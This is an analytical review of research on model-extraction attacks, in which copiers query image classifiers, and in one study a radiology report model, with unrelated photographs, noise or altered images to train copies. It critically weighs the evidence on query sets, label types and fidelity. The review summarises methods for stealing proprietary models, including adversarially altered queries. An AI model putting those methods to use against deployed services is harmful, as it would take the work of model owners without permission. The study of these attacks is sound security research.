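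This conclusion is much weaker than it looks because of how the group chose the images. They picked 100 domain images from each class at random, but chose the non-domain images for their closeness to those. For each domain image, they searched a pool of 200,000 and took three neighbours that the target had given the same class, moving to the next neighbour if one was already in use. On the digit map this gives 1,000 domain images and 3,000 non-domain ones, or 1.5% of the pool. The map would look much the same if nearly all the other photographs lay far from every digit. The group does point out that the map contains only a small fraction of the photographs, and expects the full set to spread over a much larger region.

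Before the mapping, the group also standardised the two kinds of image separately. From each of the 4,096 numbers they subtracted its average for that kind of image, then divided by its standard deviation. Suppose one of these numbers is 8, 10 and 12 for three digits and 1, 2 and 3 for three photographs. The two sets of values do not overlap. The digits have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the photographs have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so both sets become −1, 0 and 1. After this treatment, the map cannot show whether the photographs as a whole lie somewhere else in feature space, which is one of the things it was supposed to show.

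### What t-SNE keeps and what it loses

Even with a random choice of images, a t-SNE map would be a poor guide to distance. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, describe how the method works. For each point i, it gives every other point j a share of i's attention, which is large for near points and small for distant ones:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_j - x_i \rVert^2 / 2s_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert x_k - x_i \rVert^2 / 2s_i^2}}$$

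The width sᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of point i reaches. The algorithm chooses a width for each point, larger where points are sparse, so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then computes similar shares for the points on the flat map, using a different function of distance, and moves those points until the two sets of shares match as closely as possible.

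The formula has the same form as softmax and the same limitations. Each point's shares must sum to 1, so even a point that is far from everything has neighbours. Adding the same amount C to every squared distance also leaves the shares unchanged, because the factor e^(−C/2sᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters, so the distances are 1 and 3. If we add 1,000 to both squared distances, the distances become 31.6 and 31.8. The clusters have practically vanished, but t-SNE has exactly the same solutions as before.

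Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that a clear separation on the map does not show how strong the separation was in the original data. They also prove that no t-SNE map can place one point very far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside the clusters of ordinary points. Non-domain photographs could well contain such outliers, so a photograph inside the cluster of sevens is not necessarily close to any seven in the original data.

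Positions inside a cluster are no more reliable. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. The map separated the caps correctly but lost the arrangement of points within each cap. The same problem could affect the observation that non-domain images surround the centres of the domain clusters.

The maps have some value. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues review, guarantee that t-SNE will display clusters when the data contain sufficiently well separated ones, so one would expect coloured clusters of digits and expressions from targets that classify well. But whether non-domain photographs reach the same region depends on distances, which one could measure without a map by drawing photographs at random and calculating how far each lies from the nearest domain image in all 4,096 dimensions.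 For now, the accuracy of the copies is much better evidence that the labels were informative than the maps meant to explain that accuracy.

### Where the networks look

The 2021 paper also compares heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a network's answer. The group made them with layer-wise relevance propagation. As *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) explains, this method starts from the score of the predicted class and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, without adding or losing any of it. The simplest rule is

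$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

where Rₖ is the relevance of unit k in one layer, aⱼ is the activation of unit j in the layer before it, and wⱼₖ is the weight between them. If unit k has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier units, those units get 4 and 2. At the end of the process every pixel has a share of the original score.

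The heatmaps of target and copy looked alike. For expressions, both had their highest values around the mouth and eyes, and for digits, along the edges of the strokes and inside them. They differed most for actions. Copies trained on more photographs had heatmaps that concentrated more on the object in the picture. The group took this as a sign that the copies had learned the target's way of classifying and were not merely relying on irrelevant features.

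Heatmaps can also be similar because some methods largely trace the outlines in the image, whatever the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. The heatmaps from two of the methods did not change at all, even after all the learned weights had been replaced. The study also trained networks on random labels, so that they could only guess. Many methods still produced sensible-looking heatmaps of a digit for such a network, according to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same problem with relevance propagation on VGG-16, the combination that the Brazilian group used. The outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap after several blocks of layers had random weights.

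The 2023 thesis adds the controls that the paper lacked. It measures how strongly the target's heatmaps correlate with those of other networks on the same images. A network with ordinary pretrained weights but a random last layer gave only weak correlations, so outlines alone do not explain the resemblance. A second target, trained on the same domain images as the first but not on its outputs, gave high correlations. The copies' correlations were about as high as the second target's on actions, digits, expressions and traffic signs. On objects, pedestrians and house numbers, they were positive but followed a different pattern.

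The copies seem to use the right parts of the image, which supports the claim that they learned the task. It is much weaker evidence that they copied a particular target, because a network that had copied nothing resembled the target just as closely.

### Limits that the group acknowledges

In 2018 the group acknowledged that they had tried few tasks, and that those tasks had few classes. They suggested tests with hundreds or thousands of classes. The largest task in the 2021 paper had 101 classes, the most in either paper. It had the lowest relative accuracy and needed the most photographs.

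The 2021 paper adds that a small network cannot fully reproduce a large one, which is also true of distillation in general. The method is also limited by its need for labels in every class. Natural photographs met this requirement in all seven tasks, but images made of random pixels did not. The group left it to later work to determine whether the method succeeds against targets hardened against adversarial examples, and whether it extends to tasks such as detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them.

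## Were the query images really outside the problem domain, and were the comparisons fair?

In 2018, Correia-Silva and colleagues used a single set of non-domain photographs for all their tasks, reasoning that these photographs differed from the images in every domain they tested. That was not true for the classifier of everyday objects, which sorted pictures into airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, horses, ships and trucks. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, about sixty kinds of bird, and many kinds of car, truck and ship. COCO labels 80 kinds of object, which cover all nine of the classifier's classes except deer, if a boat counts as a ship.

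The 2021 paper describes the query images inconsistently. Correia-Silva and colleagues write in one place that the images come "from classes that are not related to the problem domain", and in another that they are "not necessarily related" to it. Only the second, looser description fits the object task.

The object target learned from 45,000 pictures, so the copier would have had as many pictures of the target's classes if they made up just 1.5% of the 3,088,392 images in the 2021 query set. Dogs alone account for more than a tenth of ImageNet's classes, so the copier almost certainly had more pictures of the target's classes than the target's owner did.

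### Which tasks are the strongest tests

The other tasks overlap less with the query set. The table ranks them from the strongest test of the hypothesis to the weakest, judging by what the two collections generally contain. The ranking is approximate because the group did not count how many query images resembled each domain.

| Task | Related content in ImageNet and COCO | Copy's relative accuracy |
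|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Printed numerals on clocks and shirts, very little handwriting | 99.6% |
| Crosswalks in satellite pictures | Crosswalks seen from the street, few views from above | 99.2% |
| House numbers | Numbers that happen to appear on buildings and vehicles | 99.0% |
| Traffic signs | Street scenes, plus a class for street signs in ImageNet and one for stop signs in COCO | 100.0% |
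| Facial expressions | Many people, but few posed faces that fill the picture | 98.1% |
| Human actions | Many people playing sports or using the same equipment | 96.7% |
| Pedestrians | Many people in streets; "person" is COCO's most common class | 99.7% |
| Everyday objects | Nearly all the target's classes | 98.4% |

Relative accuracy doesn't rise towards the bottom of the table, as it should if copying worked only because of overlap. This is a rough comparison, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. But the copies of the digit and crosswalk classifiers did very well even though the query images included hardly any pictures of digits on paper or streets from above. These two results are much better evidence for the hypothesis than the result for objects.

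### The Visual Domain Decathlon

This ranking could change because both papers list the Visual Domain Decathlon, a collection made for a 2017 competition, as part of the query set. ImageNet is one of its ten parts. The other nine include house numbers, pedestrians, human actions, German traffic signs and handwritten characters, according to the dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. If the group queried all ten parts, most of the tasks in the table were weaker tests of copying with unrelated images than they appear.

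For pedestrians and house numbers, the problem would be worse. According to Correia-Silva's 2023 thesis, the group took the images for these two tasks from the Decathlon. The house-number target's 47,217 training images and 26,040 test images exactly match the sizes of the Decathlon's training and validation sets. A query set that included the whole Decathlon would therefore have contained both the target's training images and its test images. Removing duplicates would not have helped, because the group only looked for them within the query set.

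The group probably used only the ImageNet part of the Decathlon. Both papers mention the Decathlon in brackets after the word "ImageNet", which suggests that the word refers to the Decathlon's version of ImageNet. But neither the papers nor the thesis says so outright. A list of the files the group queried would settle it. The other nine parts have 329,737 images in total, so they could have made up at most about 11% of the 2021 query set. For a later version of their software, the group assembled a query set of 1,270,431 images from ImageNet's 2012 competition alone, so that set includes nothing from the other nine parts.

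The Decathlon may also have added duplicate photographs to the query set. Its ImageNet pictures are shrunk so that the shorter side is 72 pixels. The group removed only files that were identical bit for bit, so a photograph and its shrunken version would both have stayed in. The 3,088,392 images may therefore show considerably fewer distinct scenes.

### How others have measured overlap

A simple way to measure overlap is to compare class names. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) did this in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, when they tested Knockoff Nets, a copying method similar to Copycat, with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. They found that ImageNet shared 42% of the labels in Caltech, which has 256 kinds of object, and 1% of those in CUBS, which has 200 species of bird. It had none of the labels for a set of retina images graded for diabetic eye disease.

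Atli and colleagues also reported no overlap for CIFAR-10, the source of Copycat's object task. The pictures do overlap, even though the class names don't match. For example, CIFAR-10 has one class called "dog", whereas ImageNet has separate classes for beagles, pugs and other breeds. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that the two collections share "families of classes".

The figure for birds is misleading for the same reason. The query set had 100 photographs from each ImageNet class, so it contained about 6,000 of birds, roughly as many as the 5,994 used to train the CUBS target. Most of the query birds were of other species, but they shared features such as beaks, wings and plumage with the birds in CUBS.

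The results for individual CIFAR-10 classes suggest that this hidden overlap helps. ImageNet has no class for deer and only one for ordinary horses, and few query images received either label. The copy classified 84% of deer correctly, compared with the target's 95%, and 79% of horses, compared with 96%. For each of the other eight classes, it kept at least 92% of the target's accuracy. The copy may have done worse on deer and horses because it saw few real ones or because it had few training examples with those labels, and these results are not enough to tell which.

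Atli and colleagues also built a detector to distinguish a target's own images from ImageNet photographs, which offers another way to measure overlap, based on the pictures themselves. It recognised 99% of both kinds for the retina target and 93% for the bird target. For Caltech it recognised only 63% of the ImageNet photographs and 56% of the Caltech ones, not much better than guessing. The 96% for CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret because the group enlarged its pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the detector may have relied on blur rather than on what the pictures showed.

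### Why papers define non-domain images differently

Researchers use at least three criteria to decide whether an image is outside the domain. Correia-Silva and colleagues mostly go by the image's subject, so a face is a domain image for an expression classifier. Atli and colleagues describe the query images in Knockoff Nets as coming from a different distribution than the target's training images, a criterion that also covers properties such as resolution and framing. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines "universal thief datasets" as large and diverse public collections, and likens them to Copycat's non-domain images. Its criterion is that the copier can choose the images without knowing anything about the domain.

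An ImageNet photograph of a beagle sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier matches the problem domain in subject, since the classifier has a class for dogs, but not in distribution, since the photograph is large and sharp and the classifier learned from tiny ones. If the copier sent all of ImageNet without knowing what the classifier did, the photograph is also part of a universal thief dataset.

The same source of images can count as domain data in one paper and non-domain data in another. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied CIFAR-10 classifiers using CINIC-10, which they treated as problem-domain data. Most CINIC-10 images are ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, reduced to the size of CIFAR-10 images. Copycat also used ImageNet for its object task, but as non-domain data.

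Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and had to classify the query images themselves, because few of the papers stated what the copier was assumed to know or have. They used four categories: original data, problem-domain data, non-problem-domain data, and no real data. If a copier used one half of a collection and the target had trained on the other half, they classified the copier's half as original data, although the target had never seen it. If a generator learned from real photographs but the copy trained only on generated images, they called the attack data-free.

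They classified supposedly non-domain query sets as non-domain even when these partly overlapped with the domain, because in every such paper more than half of the images were outside it. This is a workable rule for sorting papers, but a poor test of whether a copy needs domain images, because a set of three million images could include one million from the domain and still count as non-domain.

Some researchers remove the shared classes or images from the query set, while others keep them and report how large the overlap is. Oliynyk and colleagues advise researchers to always check for overlap, and note that removing it can make an experiment more like the situation it is meant to represent. Removing the overlap from Copycat's object task would mean deleting every animal and vehicle from the query set and retraining the copy. Neither the 2018 nor the 2021 paper includes such a test.

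### Does overlap matter if a real copier has it too?

The best defence of the Copycat experiments is that a real copier would have the same advantage, because someone trying to steal an object classifier has no reason to remove dogs from ImageNet first. Oliynyk and colleagues similarly argue that overlap is often unintentional and may also occur in real attacks. Atli and colleagues go further and say that a realistic copier may well know what the target does and can collect suitable images from public datasets and search engines.

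This is a good reply if the question is whether a classifier is at risk. The overlap makes the experiments more realistic, and the owner of an object classifier should take the 98.4% seriously. But the reply doesn't support the hypothesis that a copy needs no domain images, because a copy trained on thousands of dog images can't show that those images were unnecessary, however easily the copier obtained them.

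### Millions of queries against thousands

In the Copycat experiments, copies trained on non-domain images often beat copies trained on domain images. Oliynyk and colleagues object in *Attackers Can Do Better* that the non-domain copies used far more queries. The thesis gives the size of each domain set before and after the group added altered versions of the same images, so readers can calculate how unequal the 2021 comparison was.

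| Task | Domain images before alteration | Domain images after alteration | Non-domain images per domain image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | 32,428 | 101,104 | 31 |
| Handwritten digits | 55,000 | 55,000 | 56 |
| Facial expressions | 980 | 65,660 | 47 |
| Everyday objects | 11,700 | 269,100 | 11 |
| Pedestrians | 19,600 | 19,600 | 158 |
| House numbers | 26,032 | 26,032 | 119 |
| Traffic signs | 2,074 | 30,000 | 103 |

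The last column uses the number of images after alteration, so it understates the difference in variety. For facial expressions, the copier had more than 3,000 non-domain images for every original face. The domain images for human actions were video frames, and neighbouring frames are often nearly identical. The domain copies did worst on actions and traffic signs, and small, repetitive domain sets may well be the reason.

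The experiments show that millions of varied photographs can be more useful than a small set of domain images, but not that a non-domain image is as useful as a domain image. Testing that would require giving both copies the same number of queries.

Oliynyk and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, although without unrelated photographs. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that had an accuracy of 97.1%. With 45,000 queries, the copy reached 95.4% using images from CIFAR-10 itself, 91.4% using CINIC-10, and 73.8% using artificial images generated to show the same kinds of object. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the copy still reached 82.6%, which was better than with 45,000 artificial ones. How unrelated photographs would have done with the same number of queries is unknown, but the result shows that comparing copies made with different numbers of queries can hide much of the effect of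 the choice of images.

### What the missing fidelity figures leave unknown

The Copycat papers report relative accuracy but not fidelity, so they don't show how often the copy and the target agree. The thesis treats both high accuracy and high fidelity as goals but measures success with the F1-score, which doesn't compare the two networks with each other.

For some tasks this hardly matters. The digit target and its copy were both right more than 99% of the time, so they must have agreed on nearly 99% of the test images. For human actions, the accuracies of 69.2% and about 67% allow any fidelity from 36% to 98%. (These limits treat the published averages over classes as shares of images.)

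The Microsoft emotion service is the most uncertain case, because it classified only 35.1% of the test faces correctly. A faithful copy would have to reproduce its mistakes on the other 65%, and copies tend to be bad at this. Oliynyk and colleagues tested this on three CIFAR-10 targets, using copies with the same design as their targets and 45,000 images from the target's own collection. The copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers, but only 21% to 51% of their wrong ones.

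These rates allow a rough estimate of the copy's fidelity to the emotion service. If the service was also right on the 34.1% of faces that the copy classified correctly, and the copy reproduced 21% to 51% of the service's mistakes, fidelity would be between 48% and 67%. That is far below the 97.3% that the paper reports as relative accuracy. The true figure could be higher, since a service that is wrong this often may make regular mistakes that are easy to learn, such as calling most faces neutral. Correia-Silva and colleagues could have calculated the fidelity without any extra queries, because they had both networks' answers for the test faces.

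## On which tasks does copying with non-domain images work, and where does it fail?

The Copycat papers report no task on which copying failed, so evidence of its limits has to come from other groups. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried a similar method on harder tasks. They sent 60,000 photographs, compared with the Copycat group's 3 million, but received soft labels, which give a probability for each class and so carry much more information than a single class name.

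Their four target networks classified Caltech objects, CUBS birds, 67 kinds of indoor scene, and five grades of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The targets and copies were all ResNet-34 networks, a newer design than VGG-16, and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

The query images came from three collections: ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs; a set of 550,000 photographs from OpenImages, which covers 600 categories; and a pool of 2.2 million images that combined these two with the training images of all four targets. For comparison, the group also trained copies on each target's own training images, again with the target's labels.

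| Task | Target's accuracy | Copy from target's own training images | Copy from the pool | Copy from ImageNet | Copy from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 78.8% | 82.6% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 73.6% |
| Birds | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | 68.3% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| Retina disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 48.9% | 47.7% | 47.0% |

The copies made with ImageNet or OpenImages reached 81% to 96% of their targets' accuracy. Shared class names don't predict which collection works better. ImageNet's classes include 15% of the indoor scenes and OpenImages' classes only 6%, but the copy made with OpenImages did better.

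Relative accuracy overstates how well the ImageNet copy did on the retina task. The copy reached 82% of the target's accuracy, but the test set had equal numbers of each of the five grades, so guessing would score 20%. The target scored 38.1 points above guessing and the copy 27.7, which is 73% of the target's lead.

Unlike in most of the Copycat experiments, the copies trained on the targets' own images did best on all four tasks, although they had fewer images to learn from. The bird target had about 6,000 training images, a tenth of the number of ImageNet queries. An image from the target's own training set is therefore more useful for training a copy than an ImageNet photograph.

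### Letting a program choose the queries

Orekondy and colleagues also tested whether a program could learn which photographs to send. The program treats each category of the query collection, such as "goldfinch" or "ladder", as an option with a score H. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities π of picking each category. After the program has picked category z and received a reward r, it updates the scores:

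$$H(z) \leftarrow H(z) + \alpha\,(r-\bar r)\,\big(1-\pi(z)\big)$$

$$H(z') \leftarrow H(z') - \alpha\,(r-\bar r)\,\pi(z') \quad \text{for every other category } z'$$

Here r̄ is the average of recent rewards, and α is 1 divided by the number of times the program has picked that category. Suppose there are four categories with equal scores of 0, the program picks one for the second time, and the reward is 0.8 against a recent average of 0.4. The score of that category rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15 and the others fall by 0.05. Its probability goes from 25% to about 29%. (In the real system the categories form a tree, and the program makes a choice of this kind at each branch.)

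The reward can combine three quantities. The first is the gap between the target's two highest probabilities, which is large when the target is confident. The second is higher for classes that the target has rarely returned recently, and the third is higher for photographs on which the copy's output still differs from the target's.

Learned selection helped a lot with the pool. A random draw of 60,000 images from the pool contains only about 160 of the bird target's training images, which explains why the pool was hardly better than ImageNet when images were selected at random. The program learned to find the relevant images and reached 68.3% on birds after 10,000 queries, while random selection needed 60,000. With learned selection, the final result was 74.7%.

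ImageNet alone contained no such images, and the gains were small: 0.8 points for objects, 1.7 for birds and 3.4 for indoor scenes. For the bird target, the program mostly picked birds and other animals. Although the copy improved a little, this preference is weak evidence about which images improve it most, because the program was partly rewarded for the target's confidence.

On retina disease, learned selection made the ImageNet copy worse, at 44.6% instead of 47.7%. The target was confident about every photograph it received, so its confidence could not be used to identify the useful ones. This is a practical drawback of the confident answers that networks give on images very different from their training images.

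### A reproduction with two sets of results

Atli and colleagues repeated the Knockoff experiment with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and added a classifier of 43 traffic signs and a CIFAR-10 classifier as targets. The copies' reported accuracies differ so much between the early and later versions of their paper that it matters which one a reader has.

| Target | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy, early version | Best copy when batch size varied | Copy, later version | Copy from hard labels |
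|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech) | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 68.7% | 70.9% | 18.0% |
| Retina disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 53.5% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 94.7% | 94.8% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 85.4% | 88.2% | 53.6% |

The later results confirm the findings of Knockoff Nets for four of the five targets, with relative accuracies between 92% and 97%. The retina copy reached only 75%. The early results were much worse, especially for birds and CIFAR-10.

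The training settings probably explain most of the difference. In the early version the group also varied the batch size, the number of images the copy processes before each update to its weights. *Knockoff Nets* recommended 64. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 256, with the same kind of queries and labels, raised the bird copy from 41.2% to 68.7%. The best results from this test are close to the later figures for every target except retina disease.

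A poor copy doesn't always mean that the query images were unsuitable, because the training settings also affect the result. A batch size of 256 was best for birds, but for traffic signs it gave 72.6%, compared with 94.7% at 128. A copier may therefore need domain images to choose the settings, even if not to train the copy. Without traffic signs to test on, the copier can't easily tell which of those two copies is better. Atli and colleagues point out that a copier who doesn't know the task has no relevant images for choosing such settings. The copier could set aside some of the queries and check how often the copy agrees with the target on them, but agreement on unrelated photographs may be a poor guide to accuracy in the domain.

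The early version also comes close to a fair comparison between domain and non-domain queries. The group used Bing's image search to collect 380 pictures for each of the 256 Caltech classes, about 97,000 in total, and used them to copy the Caltech target. The copy reached 71.1%, while a copy made with ImageNet images at the same batch size of 256 reached 71.8%. With nearly equal numbers of queries, pictures of the right objects were no better than ImageNet images. The group calls the Bing copy far more effective than the original attack, but the 68.5% they had reported for that attack came from a different batch size. Caltech overlaps heavily with ImageNet, so the same may not hold for retinal images.

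### When the target returns only the winning class

Copying failed most clearly with hard labels (last column of the table), where the bird copy fell to 18.0% and the Caltech copy to 41.9%. The traffic-sign copy hardly changed.

These results date from the early version of the paper, whose copies were weaker. The later version appears to have updated the main reproduction but not the comparison of soft and hard labels, which would explain why the soft-label bird copy is listed at 70.9% in one place and 54.8% in another. The fair comparison for 18.0% is therefore 54.8%, and better training might well have raised both.

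Other results suggest that hard labels usually reduce accuracy by less than this. Orekondy and colleagues made the same change for their Caltech target, and the copies kept 76% to 84% of their original performance. In the early results of Atli and colleagues, the Caltech copy kept 61%. For CIFAR-10, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists a copy made with Knockoff queries that scored 87.3% with full probabilities and 83.5% with only the top class, a loss of about 4 points compared with 17.5 for Atli's group.

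Slightly more detail in the target's output recovers most of the loss. When Orekondy's group kept the target's two highest probabilities, the Caltech copies reached 91% of the original performance, and with five they reached 96%. Rounding every probability to two decimals reduced performance by only about 1%.

Hard labels do the most damage when the original classifier rarely ranks some classes first. Suppose a bird classifier gives "indigo bunting" a probability of 0.005 for each of 100,000 photographs, and some other species always scores higher. If the copy is trained on soft labels, the indigo bunting terms in the cross-entropy have a total weight of 100,000 × 0.005 = 500, as much as 500 photographs with that hard label. With hard labels the total weight is zero, so nothing in the training teaches the copy to return that class.

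### Why 101 actions worked and 200 birds did not

Copycat also used hard labels, and its copy of a classifier for 101 human actions reached 96.7% of the target's accuracy, while the hard-label bird copy reached 23%. Having twice as many classes can hardly explain the gap. Caltech has more classes than the bird dataset, CUBS, but its hard-label copy did more than twice as well. The CIFAR-10 copy also lost far more accuracy than the traffic-sign copy, although CIFAR-10 has less than a quarter as many classes.

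The number of queries per class differs much more. The action copy needed about 9,900 photographs per class, while the bird copy had an average of 500 per species. Copycat also balanced the classes, which Atli and colleagues recommend but did not do in this experiment.

Some tasks also seem easier to copy than others. Bird species can differ in small details, such as a stripe on the wing, and a copy is unlikely to learn from photographs of kitchens how the target distinguishes two sparrows. By contrast, Atli and colleagues suggest that traffic-sign classifiers are easy to copy because the signs have simple features and look similar within a class. Copycat's traffic-sign copy also matched its target.

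None of these studies varied the number of queries, the class balance and the task separately, so it is uncertain how much each contributes. Copying the bird target with about 2 million balanced hard labels would give it as many labels per class as the action task had. If that copy did well, the original failure was mostly due to too few queries.

### Query sets that miss part of the task

A large query set can still fail if its images are too alike. Atli and colleagues tried copying their other targets with retina photographs in place of ImageNet. In the later version, the copies reached between 3.9% and 41.9%. The early version tested only the traffic-sign target and reported 70%. That doesn't fit the later range unless the set-up changed, but it is still 22 points below the copy from ImageNet. The retina photographs all show much the same thing, so a target probably won't spread them over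 all its classes. A shortage of images is an unlikely cause, since the collection has more than 85,000 for training.

Even ImageNet can provide too few images for some classes. The CIFAR-10 target labelled few ImageNet photographs "deer" or "horse", and in the early version the copy recognised only 47% of deer and 46% of horses. Better training may have made up for much of the shortage in the later version, but accuracy on those two classes was still lower than on the rest.

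Copying is harder when the target returns no answer for unrelated images. Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial service that described faces. It returned no probabilities for a photograph without a face, so they queried it with two collections of faces instead of general photographs. For about $30, they obtained copies with 76% to 82% of the service's performance. The test sets were built from the service's own answers, which the group checked by hand, so the figure is closer to fidelity than to accuracy.

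### Medical images

Copying seems likely to fail on medical classifiers, because X-rays and tissue slides have little in common with holiday photographs. The retina copies did perform worse, but they were still far better than guessing.

Copying worked less well in a newer test by Wang and Luan. They copied a classifier of tissue types in pathology images, using queries from TinyImageNet, a collection of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images of kidney cells. The target classifier scored 85.7%. The copies scored 37.1% with soft labels and 40.2% with hard labels according to the paper's text, but 34.7% and 36.3% according to its table. The lower figures are probably right, because the next stage of the study starts from a network whose accuracy exactly matches the table.

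Either way, the copies had less than half the target's accuracy. With nine tissue types, guessing would score about 11%, so the copies had learned something. The target was also unusual because an earlier stage of the study had deliberately corrupted its training data, which lowered its accuracy from 93.6%. Since half of the query material was medical, the test doesn't show how well general photographs would work alone.

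Using medical images as queries doesn't guarantee a good copy either. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) copied a classifier that was 90.2% accurate at detecting gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They considered ImageNet ill-suited to the task, so they queried the classifier with 5,000 frames from ultrasound videos and received hard labels. Copies given standard training on randomly chosen frames were between 62.3% and 71.3% accurate. A method that also used frames the target had not labelled raised the best accuracy to 77.0%.

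Those queries were much closer to the domain than any ImageNet photograph, but there were few of them, and many must have been nearly identical because they came from only 64 videos. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of images in a test set of 122, so a single image changes the accuracy by 0.8 points, and small differences between these copies mean little.

### Models that write reports

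Most of this research concerns classifiers, but Zhao and colleagues also cite work on copying the object detectors of self-driving cars and on copying models that combine images with language. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) measured how well general photographs work for copying CheXagent, an image-language model that writes radiology reports on chest X-rays. They queried it with small photographs of everyday things from CIFAR-100, using at most 1,500 queries.

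The target wrote chest reports about these photographs, but they were simple and repetitive and rarely mentioned a disease. To get more varied reports, the group had a language model write descriptions of healthy and diseased chests. They then used Goodfellow and colleagues' method for making adversarial examples to alter the photographs so that the unfinished copy would associate them with those descriptions. The target reported an enlarged heart when given an altered picture of a mushroom.

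The scores below measure how well the medical findings in a report match a radiologist's, on two collections of X-rays. One copy started from IDEFICS, a general model for images and text. The other started from CheXagent itself, with its language part replaced by a version without medical training.

| Copy and test collection | Before copying | Plain photographs | Altered photographs | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
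| IDEFICS, MIMIC-CXR | 0.7 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 20.7 |
| IDEFICS, IU X-ray | 0.3 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 26.1 |
| CheXagent variant, MIMIC-CXR | 0.6 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| CheXagent variant, IU X-ray | 0.5 | 22.0 | 25.8 | 26.1 |

The IDEFICS copies are the better test, because the other copy contained much of the target from the start. They reached 54% to 60% of the target's score with plain photographs and about 75% with adversarially altered ones. Adversarial changes therefore helped with copying, although they made the original argument for the hypothesis harder to believe.

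It is less clear how much the copies learned about reading X-rays. Many real reports describe a normal chest, so a copy that wrote the same normal report every time would get some of the findings right. Comparing the copies' scores with the score of one fixed normal report would show how much this matters. The gain from altered photographs is more convincing, because those photographs produced reports with more abnormalities.

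Shen's group also altered real chest X-rays in the same way, expecting this to set an upper limit. With these X-rays, the IDEFICS copy scored only 7.9 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 14.1 with photographs altered by the same amount. The group thinks the changes spoiled the X-rays, so we can't infer much from this result about how unaltered X-rays would compare with photographs as queries.

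## Do the query images have to be natural photographs?

Copycat's training procedure does not require the query images to show anything. To test whether photographs were necessary, Correia-Silva and colleagues also sent their targets 3 million images of random pixels. The targets assigned labels so unevenly that the group could not get enough examples of every class, and they concluded that copying with random pixels does not work. They published no accuracy for a copy trained on noise, so the test does not show how much a copy could have learned from those labels.

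### Why noise covers so little of feature space

Two images of noise differ at almost every pixel, but the deeper layers of a network respond to patterns across larger areas, and at that scale all noise is nearly the same. If the brightness of each pixel is a random number between 0 and 1, single pixels have a standard deviation of 0.29. The average over a block of 32 by 32 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.29 ÷ √1,024, or 0.009, so about 95% of blocks average between 0.48 and 0.52. In a photograph, a block of sky may average 0.9 and a block of shadow 0.1.

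Filters for edges and textures respond to noise, but about equally in every part of every image, so later layers receive almost the same input each time. Noise images therefore end up close together in feature space. If that small region belongs to one or two classes, nearly all the noise gets those labels. This fits the earlier finding by Goodfellow's group that almost half of the labels a CIFAR-10 classifier confidently gave to noise were "frog".

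### Small networks that noise can copy

Noise is sometimes useful, however. In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) copied four ten-class classifiers of small grey pictures using 600,000 images of black and white pixels. The share of white pixels ranged from 1% to 91%, so the images at least differed in overall brightness. They had soft labels, knew the target's design, and gave extra weight to rare classes.

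| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Noise images in the rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 95.9% | 198 |
| Japanese characters | 94.8% | 81.2% | 272 |
| Clothing | 92.2% | 75.3% | 12 |
| Letters from A to J | 88.6% | 10.5% | 3,950 |

Class balance does not explain every row. The letter classifier, in the last row, spread its labels over the noise more evenly than the other three classifiers, yet its copy did no better than guessing and returned the same letter for most test images.

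Adding structure to the noise helped a great deal. In a smaller test on digits, with about 60,000 images, a copy trained on independent black and white pixels reached 76.6% accuracy. A copy trained on images from the Ising model, a physics model of magnets that makes each pixel depend on its neighbours, reached 98.0%. Part of that gap may have another cause, since the Ising images mixed ten strengths of dependence while the independent pixels all had the same 50% chance of being white. But 98.0% is also higher than the 95.9% in the table, which took ten times as many images.

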